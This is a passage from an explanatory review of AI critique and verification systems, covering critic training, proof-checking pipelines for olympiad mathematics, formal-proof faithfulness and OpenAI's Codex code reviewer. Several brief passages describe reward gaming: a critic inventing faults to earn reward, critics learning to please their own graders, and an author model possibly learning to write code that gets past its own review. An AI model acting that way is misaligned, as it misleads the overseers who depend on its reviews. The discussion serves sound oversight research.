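| Llama reviser, 8B → 70B | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

An 8B model with the same name prefix did the revising in the first two rows. A judge rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revised texts were barely better. Switching to a larger reviser while keeping the critique fixed raised the gain by two to three times as much as switching to a larger critic. Some of that advantage may come from larger models being better writers, which the comparison can't rule out because it doesn't include a larger reviser working without a critique.

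A higher-rated critique can be less useful to the reviser. In one example, the task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its plot and themes. The 8B critic suggested adding a former rival and showing how the hero's journey affected other people, and the 8B reviser did most of it. The 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. Its critique was rated higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser adopted only isolated pieces, and the score for following the critique fell from 8.75 to 3.50. This case was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it shouldn't be taken as typical.

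They then trained 8B critics with a reward that depends partly on what the reviser does with the critique. A judge reads the assignment, draft, critique and revision, then gives a single score based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it and whether that aspect of the text improved. The next table shows how much Qwen3-8B improved its drafts with different kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

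| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the text | +0.97 |
| General advice, the same for every text | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| Critique by gpt-oss-120B, without special training | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the rated quality of its critiques | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with the combined score | +2.78 |

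Revising without any critique achieved about a third of the largest gain. The rest depended on the critique's content, since a critique that the same critic wrote of another text was worse than none. Training a critic on ratings of its critiques also worked better than using the much larger untrained model, so such ratings have some value.

It is fair to worry that these results may only reflect the biases of one company's model, since gpt-oss-120B was the judge. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the same revisions, and it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs that neither model scored as a tie. They also trained the author model on the revisions and had people compare the resulting versions on 50 assignments. People preferred the version trained with the new critic on 35 assignments and the version trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques on 7, with 7 ties and one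 undecided.

Rating a critique on its own therefore can't establish how much it will help a particular reviser. That requires giving the critique to that reviser and comparing the result with a revision made without it. But a human judge deciding whether to accept a piece of work needs to know about serious faults even if the reviser can't repair them, and a critic trained to help a weak reviser might learn to leave such faults out.

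Cupiał and colleagues found a similar pattern on tasks with checkable answers. They tested thirteen open-weight models as both critics and revisers, in every pairing, with up to ten attempts per problem. Which model revised explained 77–97% of the variation in gains, while which model critiqued explained only 1–12%. But the reviser figure overstates how much depends on a reviser's use of feedback, because some models also gain more than others from simply trying again. In 29–41% of the pairs of models they could compare, the one that solved fewer problems was the more helpful critic.

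Models that revise can also score similarly until they receive feedback. On a set of coding problems, *Seq@K* found that the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart after five fresh attempts. The gap grew to 51.7 points when the models saw details of the tests they had failed. On an instruction-following test, feedback instead narrowed the gap among seven models from 33.3 points to 6.7.

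### Can a weaker model help a stronger one?

If a critic doesn't have to be a better solver than the reviser, a weak model might help supervise a stronger one. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. A 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised the answers of Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, to science questions from GPQA Diamond and prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model criticised Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 AIME problems.

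The last two columns count a question as solved if any of 16 final answers was right.

| Test | One answer | One answer, revised | 16 answers | 16 answers, each revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51% | 51.99% | 83.84% | 90.40% |
| IFEval | 61.61% | 72.11% | 77.82% | 90.76% |
| AIME | 71.67% | 75.00% | 86.67% | 90.00% |

The gain on AIME is two problems in each case, but the weak model solved only 40% of the AIME problems by itself, so it was clearly the worse of the two at math.

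The experiment lacks an obvious control, revision without a critique, but another condition gives some evidence of what it would show. The researchers looked for critiques that had led Phi-4 to spoil a right answer, and used one such critique for all 16 answers to the question. IFEval accuracy was still 87.99%, so about four fifths of the gain remained even with a critique chosen to be bad. A second attempt without a critique would probably have achieved most of that gain. On GPQA the same treatment gave 83.33%, slightly less than with no revision. The critique's content clearly matters there, but a misleading critique can do harm, so this result doesn't show what Phi-4 would have scored by revising without one.

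Jin and colleagues raised GPQA accuracy to 92.42% by choosing a critique that had led to a correct revision and using it for all 16 answers. They take this as a sign that good critiques contain guidance that applies to different drafts. But GPQA is multiple choice, so a critique that only named the right option would work just as well across drafts.

In experiments that include retries without feedback, those retries account for much of the gain. Cupiał and colleagues compared retries without feedback, retries with the model's own feedback, and retries with feedback from whichever critic worked best for each reviser. They measured gains over the first answer after up to ten attempts, and in every condition a checker ended the loop once the answer was right.

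| Task | Retry without feedback | Own feedback | Best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Competitive programming | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Language puzzles | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

Retrying accounted for 43% to 56% of the gain seen with the best critic. The rest is a large benefit from good feedback, though choosing the best of 13 critics after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates it.

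Feedback sometimes adds nothing. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* gave small code-writing models either real results from running their programs or a placebo message, and found no significant difference. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), agents had six tries at tasks such as using a web page. Of three methods for learning from written feedback, one beat plain retrying in five of six settings, but none beat it with every model and task.

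Xi and colleagues provide better evidence that a weak critic can help. They had their 7B critics advise a 72B reviser. On a set of 500 maths problems, accuracy rose from 79.14% to 80.34% with the two-stage critic, and to no more than 79.40% with critics trained in other ways. On TheoremQA, it rose from 21.38% to 23.50% with the two-stage critic, and to no more than 21.75% with the others. The reviser got a second attempt with every critic, so the difference in accuracy must come from the critiques, although it is only one or two points.

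Jin and colleagues also used weak critiques to train the strong model to answer as if it had received a critique. IFEval accuracy rose from 61.60% to 68.74% at its best. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, a small Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, but fell back to 39.26% by the end of training. The method kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so it required an answer key, which someone supervising work too difficult to check wouldn't have.

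## Mathematical proofs: grading objections and checking the critic

An answer key shows whether a final answer is right, but not whether the argument behind it is sound. Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, found that even the official solution to one question in the 2025 International Physics Olympiad gives a wrong formula followed by the right number. Models also often reach right answers by faulty reasoning, and some automatic graders miss this because they give full marks for any correct final answer.

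Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, and graders mark the whole argument. This makes the IMO a good test of critics. It is also a hard one, because every written proof leaves something out, so a critic can always ask for more detail or describe a gap that isn't there. Planning puzzles have a sound checker, VAL, but no such checker can read ordinary mathematical prose and determine whether an objection is right. A system that revises proofs therefore has to decide which objections are serious and which to believe.

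### Critical errors and justification gaps

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, used one model as author, critic and reviser:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer, and allow it to present a partial result.
2. It reviews and improves the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) on thinking per request and almost always used them up in step 1, so this step gives it a second budget.
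3. In a separate request, it acts as the critic. It checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report, which quotes the place where each fault occurs. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
4. It reviews the bug report and deletes false alarms. This step is optional.
5. It corrects the solution and goes back to step 3. If it disagrees with an objection, it should reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding, as an author might after a mistaken referee report.
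6. The system accepts or rejects the solution.

The critic gives each objection one of two grades. A critical error is a false statement or an invalid inference that breaks the argument. A justification gap is a step that may be true but that the proof doesn't properly support.

In an invented example, the claim is that if a whole number n is divisible by neither 2 nor 3, then n² − 1 is divisible by 24.

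| Step | Proof | Critic's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1) | Correct |
| 2 | Since n is odd, this product is divisible by 8 | Justification gap: true, but the proof gives no reason |
| 3 | Since n is not divisible by 3, n − 1 is | Critical error: if n = 5, then n − 1 = 4 |
| 4 | The product is divisible by 8 and by 3, and so by 24 | Not checked, because it relies on step 3 |

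The claim is true, so the critic can't tell from the conclusion that anything is wrong. At step 2, the critic explains what is missing, assumes that the product is divisible by 8, and reads on, so an early gap doesn't stop it from finding later faults. At step 3, it explains the error and skips whatever depends on that error, but it would still check an independent part of the proof, such as a separate case.

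Both faults are easy to repair. One of the two consecutive even numbers n − 1 and n + 1 is divisible by 4, so their product is divisible by 8. One of the three consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1 is divisible by 3, and since n is not, the product of the other two is also divisible by 3.

The grade records how a step fails, which doesn't always match how serious the failure is. The critical error above can be fixed with one more sentence, whereas a gap can skip the whole difficulty of a problem. Huang and Yang therefore distinguish major gaps, which can make a proof fail, from minor ones, which may just be concise writing. Complaining that step 4 doesn't mention that 8 and 3 have no common factor would be a nitpick.

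### Five clean passes

The system accepts a solution only if it passes the critic's check five times. It rejects a solution if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up. The paper gives no limit on the number of iterations before rejection, but Reeves's article *Winning an IMO Gold Medal with Prompt Engineering* puts it at ten and specifies that the five passes must be consecutive.

Repeated checks help when a critic misses faults by chance. If a critic overlooks a certain error 30% of the time and its checks are independent, it would overlook the error five times in a row only 0.24% of the time. But false alarms also add up. A critic that objects to a sound proof 10% of the time would pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. Because a failed check leads to another revision rather than immediate rejection, a false alarm usually means extra work, plus some risk that the reviser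 breaks a good proof.

But the same model may miss the same error every time. Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO was to find the smallest number of tiles that will cover a grid in a certain way. Gemini correctly showed that 4,048 tiles are enough, then tried to prove that no smaller number would do. It assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's. According to Reeves, Yang attributed the failure mainly to the critic.

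Huang and Yang did not measure their critic's accuracy. From long use, they had the impression that it seldom missed critical errors, and that the steps it called critical errors nearly always needed some revision, even when the label was too harsh. It was less reliable when it flagged justification gaps, some of which were steps that no mathematician would bother to spell out.

Other systems have adopted similar rules. *VeriMath* (2026), which generates school mathematics questions, accepts a question after three clean passes in a row. Any failure resets the count to zero, and the system discards a question that reaches the repair limit.

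### The pipeline against the best of 32 samples

Huang and Yang report that the pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems with each of three models. They compare this with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and selected the best.

| Model | Best of 32 | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | about 85.7% |
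| Grok-4 | 21.4% | about 85.7% |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | about 85.7% |

(Five complete solutions earn 35 of the 42 points, or 83.3%. The figure of 85.7% corresponds to 36 points.)

The difference is large, but not all of it comes from the critiques. Thirty-two attempts by Gemini use at most about a million thinking tokens per problem, while Reeves puts the pipeline at 300,000 to 5 million. One problem took eight independent runs. The published software, *IMO 2025 Problem Solver* (Yang and Huang, 2025), runs ten copies of the pipeline at once by default, and its instructions recommend 10–20 for hard problems. Huang and Yang also checked the proofs themselves, without official marking. They didn't try using their critic to choose among fresh attempts, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from revising proofs and how much from applying a strict test before accepting them.

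The first successful runs on Problems 1 and 2 included hints to use induction and analytic geometry, respectively. The pipeline later solved both without hints, at a higher cost.

A test by outsiders is more convincing. MathArena ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7%. This test also didn't compare the pipeline with an equal number of fresh attempts by Gemini.

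Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, got much weaker IMO results from a similar loop, even though they used the newer Gemini 3 Pro. They marked the final proofs by hand:

| Method | Points out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 13 | 129,000 |
| Loop with 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Loop with checks of smaller and smaller parts | 22 | 985,000 |

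Most of the gain came from Problem 3, where the score rose from 0 to 6 or 7. On Problem 5 it fell from 6 to 4 in both loops, so revision can lower the score of a nearly complete proof. The loops used around a million tokens in all, fewer than Huang and Yang sometimes used on a single problem. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results, though stricter marking could also have contributed.

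### When one objection should outweigh many approvals

If several critics read a proof and only one objects, a majority vote would accept it. Huang, Tang and colleagues argue that accepting it is usually a mistake, because each critic is unlikely to find an error in a long proof, and one that does will often be outvoted. In their tests, majority voting barely improved on a single check, whereas rejecting a proof after any objection worked better as they added checks.

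The paper's best method checks the whole proof first, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it finds a fault. On 1,000 IMO-level solutions that people had graded, this method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5 mini caught from about 66% to 81.6%, but the share of correct proofs that the model accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%.

Some of those apparent false alarms were real faults that the human graders had overlooked. The researchers went through cases in which a model had rejected a proof labelled as right:

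| Model | Critical fault | Minor fault | No real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The samples are small, and the people judging the objections had also designed the method. But the difference between the first three models and the last is large enough to matter despite these limitations. A rule that rejects a proof over any single objection suits a critic whose objections are mostly real. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same rule would mainly reject good proofs.

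Evidence from the Physics Olympiad independently supports the idea that strong critics find faults in reference material. Huang had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the questions and official solutions, and it found several errors that Huang then confirmed. In one case, one diagram showed an object moving towards the sun and another showed it moving away. As critics improve, a test with flawed labels will increasingly count their best objections as mistakes.

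### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the second critic

Huang and Yang relied on prompts to make an existing model behave like a careful critic. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained one for the purpose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with 17,503 problems from an online collection of competition problems. A model wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians scored a sample on a three-point scale:

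- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The critic reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the score. At first, its reward was

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|,

provided that it followed the required format. This formula takes no account of the objections themselves. Suppose the experts gave the divisibility proof above a score of 0. A critic could invent a fault in step 1, predict 0, and collect the full reward.

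Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic to check the first one's objections. Mathematicians rated a set of critiques to show it what to look for. A critique gets 0 if all its objections are unfounded and 0.5 if only some of them are. It gets 1 if they all hold up, unless its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the faults it lists, in which case it gets 0.5. The reward for the first critic then became the old reward multiplied by this rating. For the divisibility proof, it would work out like this:

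| Critique | Predicted score | Old reward | Second critic's rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the error in step 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds it, but also invents a fault in step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only invents a fault in step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rating in the last row follows from the second critic's instructions, which tell it to accept a critique that raises no objections, even if the proof is obviously wrong. This critic's role is to catch false alarms, while the predicted score penalises a critic for passing a bad proof. Neither part of the reward requires a complete list of faults, so the critique in the first row earns full marks without mentioning the gap in step 2.

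On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. So the critic gave more truthful reasons but did not get better at telling good proofs from bad ones. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the second critic that gave these ratings had also supplied the reward in training, and the first critic may have partly learned to write critiques that the second rates highly, whether or not they are correct.

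The second critic also reduced the need for human labels. The first critic wrote several critiques of each new proof. Whenever a critique raised an objection, the second critic assessed it several times, and the majority verdict decided whether it held up. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no objection held up, the proof got a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

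The approach relies on objections being easy to check once they are stated. This is less obvious when the objection is only that a step needs more justification.

### Teaching the author to doubt its own proof

Shao and colleagues also trained a model to write proofs, with the critic's score as its reward. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to label the proof correct even when the trained critic easily found faults.

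The self-assessment counts for 24% of the author's reward and the proof for 76%. The author earns the smaller part only to the extent that its predicted score agrees with the critic's and the second critic finds the author's objections to its own proof justified. An author that submits a worthless proof and explains what is wrong with it can earn 24% of the full reward, while one that claims the same proof is correct earns nothing.

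To test whether this helped over several rounds, the team used 31 problems considered for the 2024 IMO. The proof-writing model wrote a proof and assessed it, then revised it up to seven times or until it gave itself full marks. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. Choosing the proof with the highest self-assigned score from 32 parallel runs gave much better results than the average run, so the self-assessments helped identify better proofs. However, DeepSeek's own critic scored the proofs, and the experiment had no condition in which the model made eight fresh attempts.

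Human experts marked the competition results, which came from a much larger search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques before the first revision. It then kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight critiques, preferring critiques that had found faults. From each pairing of a proof with a critique, the model wrote one revised proof. The process ran for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

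The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for most of the unsolved problems the model had correctly identified what was wrong with its proof. A system that recognises its failures is much more useful than one that only succeeds often, though it is unclear how far this result would hold for a search that used less compute.

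### Critics in ordinary language in 2026

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so no critic is needed to establish that the proof is valid. The kernel is a sound checker in the same sense as VAL. Google DeepMind (2025) used this approach for the 2024 IMO, where its systems solved four problems after experts had translated them into formal language. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think model solved five problems working entirely in ordinary language, and the competition's officials marked its proofs.

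Formal proof can take a lot of computation. Huang, Tang and colleagues cite one system that needed an average of hundreds of requests and millions of tokens to solve a single Putnam problem. Many systems in 2026 therefore still use critics that read and write ordinary mathematical prose.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses such critics to mark proofs for 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science. The first step checks that the results a proof cites match their original sources. GPT-5.5 then judges the proof three times, and the proof passes if at least two verdicts are favourable. One of the researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, which is encouraging but still compatible with an error rate of about one in four among accepted proofs. The two-out-of-three rule also lets two approvals overrule a single correct objection.

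Other systems keep track of individual claims. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of what remains to be proved. In one successful run, the agent had to withdraw a mistaken diagnosis of its own before it could resolve the remaining steps.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) checks claims while the author is still working, and sends back any refutation with a counterexample. An author that tries to finish without an approved answer has to continue, up to three times for each final claim. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, the author solved three problems with the critic that it had failed alone, and lost none that it had solved alone. In one of the three, the author first gave the same wrong value with and without the critic, but corrected it when the critic refuted it. Three problems are too few to estimate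 the benefit, although the method also gained more tasks than it lost on two sets of computing problems.

### Checking what the formal statement means

The Lean kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but that statement may not be the one somebody wanted to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives as an example the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful formal version states that the set contains a point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every point y in the set.

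One faulty version swaps the order of the quantifiers, so that for every y there is some x with a value at least as high. This is trivially true, because x can be the same point as y. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, and someone could later cite the result as if it were the real theorem. Another version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty. That statement is false, so the kernel would reject any attempted proof, but a system that only translates statements would not detect the error. The paper reports that current translation systems accept both versions.

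The original English sentence doesn't say that the set is non-empty either. Mathematicians take that for granted, so the faithful translation has to add the condition. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about mathematics in general, where a statement's meaning depends on earlier definitions and unstated conventions. Its test for critics contains 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, with links between nearly 5,000 matching phrases. The links let a critic identify which phrase was mistranslated instead of just rejecting the translation.

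Formal specifications of software raise the same difficulty. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) separates specifications that allow behaviour the user didn't intend from those that rule out behaviour the user did intend. No program can check for either fault, because only the user knows what they intended. A critic can still help by finding a concrete case and asking the user whether it is acceptable.

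Translation can also hide errors in a proof. *FaithformBench* (2026) stresses that a faithful translation of an invalid step must also be invalid. If a model translated step 3 of the divisibility proof as "n − 1 or n + 1 is divisible by 3", the kernel would confirm it, and the author would not learn that the written proof was wrong. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) extends this kind of review from single statements to whole Lean projects.

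*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) combines the two kinds of checking in one loop. A program first tests whether a translation is formally acceptable, and the reviser sees the language-model critic's objections only after the translation passes. The critic then looks for differences in meaning. If it raises a new objection to a revision, it re-examines the previous version until it has given five verdicts on it. If most of those verdicts include the same fault, the loop doesn't count that fault against the revision. Without this rule, an inconsistent critic could block a good revision because of an old fault it had previously missed.

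## OpenAI's Codex reviewer: which objections are worth raising

A proof-writing system can generate thousands of critiques because only other models read them, but programmers have to check each objection that an AI reviewer raises about everyday code changes. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms from the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether an objection is worth a programmer's time.

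### What the reviewer can see

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add and remove. Most earlier AI reviewers were given only those lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. The Codex reviewer can read all the project's files and run code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it compares the stated purpose of a change with what it does, follows the change's effects through the rest of the project, and runs tests.

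Changing a function to return `None` instead of an empty list causes a bug only if the code that calls it can't handle `None`. A critic that sees only the changed lines has to guess, so it may raise a false alarm or miss a real bug. A critic with the whole repository can find the callers and run them.

OpenAI had experienced engineers judge whether review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects were correct and important. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the repository and run code. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

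So better information improved both precision and recall. Changing the instructions mostly trades one for the other, as the search setting in CriticGPT did. For example, the instructions can ask GPT-5 for every possible problem or only for serious bugs it is sure about. Teams can adjust this balance with written guidelines in their repository.

The engineers found the comments hard to judge because they hadn't written the code and didn't maintain it. In a talk about the project, Trębacz recalled several comments that seemed wrong until an hour's work showed that Codex was right. Some of the "false alarms" in OpenAI's evaluation may therefore have been real faults.

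### When one objection is worth raising

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to raise objections that maximise

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F.

Here P is the chance that the objection is correct, and S is the cost saved if it is. V is the cost of checking the objection, which the programmer pays either way. F is the additional damage if the objection is a false alarm, such as an unnecessary edit. The objection is worth raising if the total is above zero. Collecting the terms that contain P gives P(S + F) > V + F, and therefore

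P > (V + F) / (S + F).

OpenAI doesn't give values for these costs. The table uses invented values, measured in minutes of a programmer's time, with V = 5 and F = 10 throughout.

| Objection | P | S | P must exceed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bug | 80% | 60 | 21% | 41 |
| Near-certain style remark | 95% | 2 | impossible | −3.6 |
| Unlikely disaster | 10% | 600 | 2.5% | 46 |
| Very unlikely disaster | 2% | 600 | 2.5% | −2.8 |

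For the likely bug, the expected saving is 0.8 × 60 = 48 minutes. Subtracting 5 minutes for checking and an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes lost to a false alarm leaves 41 minutes. The style remark would lose time even if it were certain to be right, because checking it takes longer than the 2 minutes it saves.

Ranking the objections by confidence alone would put the style remark first and the unlikely disaster third, although that disaster is worth the most. If they were ranked by severity alone, both disasters would come before the likely bug, including the one that isn't worth raising.

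The best order also depends on how much time false alarms waste and how long objections take to check. If false alarms make programmers ignore the tool, F might be 60 minutes instead of 10. The unlikely disaster is then worth only 1 minute, while the likely bug is still worth 31. If the likely bug takes an hour to check, like the comments Trębacz described, raising it loses 14 minutes on average. A critic that can run code could attach a failing test, which makes the objection more likely to be right and quicker to check.

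S should include only what the objection adds. If a project's automatic tests would catch the same bug a few minutes later, the objection saves little. Trębacz therefore wants the reviewer to complement existing tests and analysis tools instead of repeating their findings.

The formula is a goal for the system, and OpenAI's published instructions to the model don't include this calculation. In the review prompt in *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, OpenAI asks the model to report problems that the change introduces and that its author can act on. It also tells the model to put severe problems first and avoid nitpicks unless they make the change hard to understand.

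### How much the probabilities matter

The rule works only if the critic's probabilities are roughly calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the objections it considers 80% likely to be correct are correct. Mistakes in P matter most when the possible saving is large. If the critic gives the likely bug an 80% chance but such objections are right only half the time, raising it is still worth 20 minutes. But if the critic gives a disaster a 10% chance and the true figure is 2%, raising the objection seems to be worth 46 minutes and actually loses 2.8 minutes.

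Current models seem to accept objections too readily. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models access to the code and asked them whether 359 review comments were technically correct. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 each accepted 95% of the comments, and they identified only 9% and 12% of the wrong ones, respectively. About 64% of all the comments were correct, compared with 66% of those Claude accepted, so Claude's approval added almost no information.

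The researchers made most of the wrong comments in the full benchmark by taking a correct comment and reversing its meaning, changing a name in it or attaching it to the wrong piece of code. Mistakes that a critic makes naturally could be easier or harder to spot. The models also gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the test shows that they strongly tend to accept comments but doesn't measure their calibration directly.

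*CRJudgeBench* covers review comments in general. For security, *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports systematic overconfidence in three model families under each of several confidence measures. Security faults often have the largest S, so a critic's stated probabilities may be least reliable where errors do the most harm.

When Trębacz and colleagues tested the critic on known bugs, it caught a large share of them with a small computation budget. Extra computation mainly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

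### Why training needs a more sensitive critic

The same formula explains why OpenAI tolerates more false alarms from critics it uses only to train other models. No programmer reads those objections, so checking them takes almost no time. A false alarm lowers one score among a great many, but a missed fault is more serious because training then rewards the author model for writing buggy code. If V falls to 0.1 minutes and F to 1 minute, the threshold for the 60-minute bug drops from 21% to about 2%.

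In an invented example, a sensitive checker rejects 95% of buggy programs and 30% of correct ones, while a cautious checker rejects 50% of buggy programs and 2% of correct ones. With the sensitive checker, correct programs pass 70% of the time and buggy ones 5%, a gap of 65 points. With the cautious checker, the rates are 98% and 50%, a gap of 48 points. The sensitive checker therefore gives the author model a stronger incentive to write correct code, but few programmers would tolerate a reviewer that objected to 30% of their correct programs.

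This argument depends on the false alarms being fairly random. If a critic always objects to the same harmless coding pattern, the author model will learn to avoid it, which can lead to the overly cautious or stylised code that Trębacz and colleagues warn about.

A critic used during training can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the user wanted. But in ordinary use, instructions are often incomplete and conventions change, so a line that looks wrong may be deliberate. OpenAI therefore trains the reviewer whose comments users read as a separate task, though it also monitors how well that reviewer grades Codex's code.

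### What programmers did with the comments

OpenAI runs the reviewer on all its own pull requests, and by October 2025 the system was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Comments inside OpenAI that led to a code change | 52.7% |
| Pull requests written entirely by Codex that received comments | 36% |
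| Comments on those pull requests that led to a code change | 46% |
| Comments on human-written pull requests that led to a code change | 53% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | over 80% |

These figures come from the company that makes the product, but an independent study of open-source Python projects found a similar rate. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted 2,267 comments by Codex, of which people had marked 54.8% as resolved. The rates were higher for two competitors, at 72.9% for GitHub Copilot and 67.2% for Cursor. (For another, CodeRabbit, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of its reviews.)

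Functional defects accounted for 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments but only 18.1% of Copilot's, which were more often about documentation or other ways to write the code. Such suggestions may be easier to accept and usually matter less, so Copilot's higher rate doesn't mean it is the better critic.

Changing code in response to a comment doesn't prove that the comment was correct. OpenAI's programmers often made the changes with help from Codex, and coding agents readily edit code that has nothing wrong with it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave two models Copilot's comments on five pull requests without any planted defect, and the models edited the code in 24 of 30 runs. Some edits may have been improvements, and Wynter's company sells a competing checker, but the result shows why a count of edits is weak evidence of precision.

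An unresolved comment isn't necessarily wrong either. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments from the three tools. In 67 of them the suggestion was incorrect, and in 112 the developers had chosen the existing design on purpose. But in 114 they had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved.

If we nevertheless treat 52.7% as the chance that a comment is correct, and keep the invented figures of 5 and 10 minutes, catching a real fault has to save about 18 minutes for the average comment to be worthwhile. That is plausible for a reviewer that concentrates on bugs.

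Trębacz and colleagues see the similar rates for Codex-written and human-written code as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on both. But in their test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster as they gave it less compute. Codex's remaining bugs may be harder to find. The same underlying model also writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook the same things in both roles. The team is watching for signs that the model learns to write code that gets past its own review.

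The figures in the table don't measure how many defects the reviewer misses, and a critic can score well on usefulness while missing most of them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. About 78% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems found about a third. The study did not include the Codex reviewer.

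OpenAI says fewer of its merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This is the most relevant kind of evidence because it concerns faults that got past review. But Trębacz and colleagues give no figures, and better code-writing models could have produced the same trend. Trębacz also sees people starting to rely on the reviewer's approval, which is risky when a critic can miss so many faults.

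### How Cloudflare and Anthropic filter objections

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first tried reviewing code by giving a model the changed lines and a simple prompt. The model made vague suggestions, invented syntax errors and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it (Cloudflare, *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*, 2026).

The company now uses up to seven specialised critics, covering subjects such as security, performance and documentation. They grade each objection by its likely consequences:

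- **Critical:** the fault will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it.
- **Warning:** it makes something measurably worse or creates a concrete risk.
- **Suggestion:** it is an improvement worth considering.

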